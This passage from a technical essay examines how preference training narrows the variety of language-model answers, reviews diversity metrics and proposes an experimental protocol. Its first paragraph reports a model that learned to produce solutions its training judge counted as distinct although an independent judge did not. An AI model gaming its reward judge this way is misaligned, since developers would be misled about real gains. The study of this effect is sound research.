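Lee and colleagues then rewarded the number of approaches directly, as counted by a Qwen model. This did even worse, producing between 1.43 and 1.50 approaches as counted by a GPT judge that was not used in training. In one of these runs, variety fell 18% by Qwen's count and 38% by GPT's. The model had learned to write solutions that Qwen counted as different but GPT did not. A judge can therefore measure variety well, but only if it was not used to train the model.

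### Counting only the good answers

Raw diversity gives credit for nonsense. To avoid this, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, count differences only to the extent that the answers are good. For stories, the score of a pair is

V(a) · V(b) · (1 − similarity of a and b)

where V is an answer's quality on a scale from 0 to 1. The model's score is the average over many pairs. For programs, a simple check replaces the quality rating: a program is valid if it runs without errors on a set of test inputs, and two valid programs count as the same if they give the same outputs.

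The researchers compared base, SFT and preference-trained versions of Llama models on 108 open-ended programming tasks and 100 story prompts. On stories, the preference-trained models scored 2.4 standard deviations lower than the SFT models for variety before the adjustment, but 1.5 standard deviations higher after it. They also scored higher than both the SFT and base models on programs. This is the best evidence that raw measures exaggerate the harm of preference training, since a user who wants several usable stories may get more of them from the preference-trained model.

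The score is less suitable for detecting narrowing because it counts quality twice. A model whose stories have a quality of 0.4 and an average difference of 0.7 scores 0.11. If training raises the quality to 0.8 and cuts the difference to 0.4, the score more than doubles, to 0.26. When quality doubles, the score drops only if the difference between stories falls by more than three quarters.

Comparing only the valid programs removes this problem. Preference-trained models wrote more valid programs than SFT models did, but with more duplicates among them. The increase in duplicates is the finding relevant to the prior's influence, and it matches the narrowing among correct answers that Karouzos and colleagues measured on some tasks.

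### Variety that a task calls for

Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* that evaluators should first decide what kind of difference a request calls for. They distinguish eight kinds of task. A request for the largest Spanish-speaking country has one right answer, so a model should give the same answer every time, whereas "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has many right answers. A mathematics problem may allow different methods but not different results, a riddle should vary in its creative elements, and advice should vary in viewpoint.

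Ignoring this can do damage. When the researchers used general prompts to ask for diverse answers to questions with a single right answer, models gave about two different answers in five attempts. With prompts written for each kind of task, the leading commercial models gave only one.

They also tested whether AI judges that are told the type of task agree with people about which answers differ. On 105 pairs of answers, the judges' verdicts correlated with the majority view of eleven people at 0.90 to 0.94, compared with 0.78 for embedding distance and 0.63 for vocabulary variety. The advantage came mostly from tasks with checkable answers. On creative writing, two of the three judges had correlations of 0.67 and 0.74, below the 0.79 of embedding distance, though these differences mean little with only 15 pairs. People also agreed with each other least on creative writing. No automatic measure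 can yet safely replace human readers for jokes and stories.

Jain and colleagues also found that the usual trade-off between diversity and quality nearly disappeared when they measured both in ways suited to the task. However, their quality scale had only five points, so it could miss small losses.

### A proposed test

The protocol below is an original proposal meant to isolate the effect of likelihood weighting. It combines the formula for the sharpening exponent with designs from published experiments, and nobody has yet run it as a whole. It applies to requests with several good answers, because a developer may want sharpening when only one answer is right.

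#### (a) Inspect the discarded feedback

The first step is to compute the per-token likelihood of both answers in every preference pair under the prior, then compare how often the less likely answer won in the kept pairs and in the discarded ones. This requires no training. For a method such as WPO, which discards nothing, each pair's result is counted according to its weight.

Even a modest imbalance can matter. Suppose 550 of 1,000 people choose the more familiar of two equally good jokes, and a filter drops 200 votes, 150 of them for the less familiar one. The familiar joke's share rises from 55% to 62.5%. With β at 0.1, training would then multiply its odds by 165 instead of 7.4.

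A lopsided result does not prove that the filter is harmful, because careless votes for garbled answers also produce improbable winners, so people need to rejudge a sample of the discarded pairs. Many pairs can be affected. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that an automatic tool flagged 39% of the pairs in HH-RLHF, a widely used set of human votes, as possibly mislabelled.

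It would be better to ask raters first whether each answer is acceptable, and only then which they prefer. *CleanRM* (2026) points out that a practical answer and an empathetic answer can both be reasonable, whereas *Clean First, Align Later* (2025) defines data cleaning as removing or correcting unreliable labels, which assumes that every pair has a correct label. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia the first question. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts, and on 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support. Since the participants accepted 65% of all answers, independent judgements at that rate would produce about the same figure. The result therefore shows that people often accept several answers, but not that they agree on which ones.

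But some votes don't reflect a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Each rater should therefore see some pairs twice, with the order of the answers switched the second time. A discarded vote is good evidence of a lost preference if raters find both answers acceptable and some reliably choose the unusual one.

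Two things could distort this test. Likelihood varies with length, language and subject, so the test should compare pairs that are similar in these respects. The new raters may also share the old raters' preference for familiar text. The new raters should not know which pairs the filter discarded, and the sample should include kept pairs for comparison.

#### (b) Train matched runs

The second step is to run the missing experiment, which compares two training runs from the same checkpoint with the same votes, prompts and number of passes, one with the weighting and one without. If the method filters pairs, the comparison run should drop the same number of pairs at random. If it weights them, a third run should shuffle the same weights among the pairs to show the effect of unequal weights that are unrelated to likelihood.

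Evaluations should compare the runs at the same KL divergence from the prior, not after the same number of steps. Weights below 1 shrink each update, so a weighted run may look more varied only because it has learned less. A theorem by Skobelev and colleagues shows that the chance that two answers match differs between two distributions by at most the square root of the KL divergence between them. A model with a KL divergence of 0.04 from the prior can therefore have changed its rate of repetition by at most 20 percentage points. This limit is useful for one-word answers, but for long answers the divergence is usually above 1, where the limit rules out nothing.

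An evaluation can compare the variety of the two models by sampling many answers to each prompt and counting the different ones that people find acceptable. The samples should come from the models' full distributions, because common samplers keep only the most likely tokens, up to a total probability of 95%, and this affects a sharper model more. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) reports an experiment in which such a sampler preserved 81% of a model's entropy at first, but only 64% after the model had trained on its own answers for five rounds.

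In the same experiment, the model grew sharper although nothing in its training weighted answers by likelihood. Most of the sharpening came from fitting a single sampled answer twice, and the rest came from the sampler's cutoff. If the two runs differ in how they generate or repeat their data, the effect of that difference could be mistaken for an effect of the weighting. Answer length is also a confound, because KL divergence can accumulate over more tokens in a longer answer. Training runs also vary by chance, so each version needs several repetitions.

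#### (c) Measure the sharpening exponent

If two answers earn the same reward, the formula for the best policy implies that their log-probabilities before and after training lie on a straight line:

log π(y) = constant + γ · log π_ref(y)

The sharpening exponent is the slope of the trained model's log-probabilities against the prior's. An evaluator can estimate it from answers to one prompt that people judge equally good. The evaluator takes the logarithm of each answer's probability under both models, then subtracts each model's average, which removes the constant. With x for the centred values of the prior and y for those of the trained model, the slope is Σxy / Σx².

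The table shows an invented example with three equally good jokes. The numbers in brackets are the centred logarithms.

| | Mugged | Espresso pun | Gap year | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.60 (0.83) | 0.30 (0.14) | 0.10 (−0.96) | |
| Run without weighting | 0.64 (0.97) | 0.28 (0.14) | 0.08 (−1.11) | 1.16 |
| Run with weighting | 0.70 (1.22) | 0.25 (0.19) | 0.05 (−1.42) | 1.47 |

For the weighted run, Σxy is 2.40 and Σx² is 1.63, so the slope is 1.47. Both runs sharpened the prior. Only the 0.31 difference between their slopes could be due to the weighting.

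The comparison run is needed because a slope above 1 can have other causes. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted the same kind of line to a small chess-playing language model before and after reinforcement learning. The reward depended only on solving puzzles, with no likelihood bonus and no KL penalty. The slope still rose from 0.99 after 50 steps to 1.13 after 750. It also varied widely between positions, and the line explained only 56% of the variation. A second method of estimating the exponent gave 1.35 for the same model, so researchers should choose their method before they see the results.

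Shen and colleagues included every legal move, good or bad, which mixes the effect of the prior with the effect of the reward. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) separates the two by using both an answer's original log-probability and its correctness to predict how much its log-probability changes. A positive slope on the original log-probability indicates sharpening. During reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, this slope went from −0.11 to +0.11, so training favoured less likely answers at first and likelier ones later. Measuring only one checkpoint could have supported either conclusion, which is a reason to test several.

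The hardest condition to meet is that the answers are equally good. In the example, the weighted run raised the odds of the mugging joke over the gap year joke from 6:1 to 14:1. With β at 0.1, ordinary training would produce the same shift if just 52% of raters preferred the mugging joke. Distinguishing 52% from an even split with reasonable confidence would take about 2,500 votes on that one pair. The matched runs help here too, because they learn from the same votes and a small difference in quality should affect both.

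The choice of answers can also bias the slope. Answers sampled only from the trained model will tend to be ones that gained probability, so some should come from the prior or from people. If researchers estimate the prior's probabilities by counting samples, errors in the counts will pull the slope towards zero and may hide real sharpening. Longer answers, such as jokes, can be worded in many ways, so the regression should use each answer's total probability across its wordings.

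The slope also doesn't show how the sharpening came about. A model that has become more confident about each token favours its common answers too, but not in the same way as one that has sharpened its distribution over whole answers. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) illustrates the difference with two-token answers, 40% of which begin with b, followed by either of two equally likely tokens. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers reduces the share beginning with b to 21%, while squaring the probabilities at each token reduces it to 31%. Finally, a slope above 1 means that a model has moved towards its own common answers, which may not be the ones people would call conventional.

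#### (d) Plant a known taste

Unlike real votes, simulated votes can come with labels that separate dissent from carelessness. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) simulated three groups of 20 raters who preferred concise, detailed or technical answers and followed that preference 80% to 85% of the time. The poem test of Wen and colleagues also used an invented taste, but every vote in that test followed it.

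To test likelihood weighting, researchers would plant two minority tastes in a real dataset, one for something the prior often produces, such as rhyming couplets, and one for something it rarely produces, such as poems in the form of a letter. The two groups of votes should be equally large and equally consistent. The researchers would also flip the same number of ordinary votes at random.

They could then compare how much of each kind of feedback the method removes. If a filter drops 60% of the flipped votes and 10% of the votes for each taste, it is removing noise, as its designers intend. If it drops 60% of the flipped votes, 10% of the votes for couplets and 55% of the votes for letters, it is treating an unusual taste as a mistake.

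It is harder to tell from the model's answers whether the taste survives training. Suppose that 30% of votes favour letters over ordinary poems. With β at 0.1, even unfiltered training would multiply the odds of a letter by about 0.0002, so both runs would produce almost no letters. The reward gap the model has learned is more informative, because it should be −0.85 without a filter and −1.54 if the filter drops half of the votes for letters. The researchers should also ask each model for a poem in the form of a letter, to check whether it can still write one.

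Preferences planted in the data for a test are simpler than real ones. A model can learn to recognize a poem written as a letter from its first word, so a method that preserves a planted preference for such poems might still lose a preference that nobody can put into words. The planted poems also have to be as good as the poems they are compared with. If the model that writes them is bad at letter poems, the other raters will vote against them because they are worse, and a filter that drops the remaining votes will have removed a preference for worse poems.
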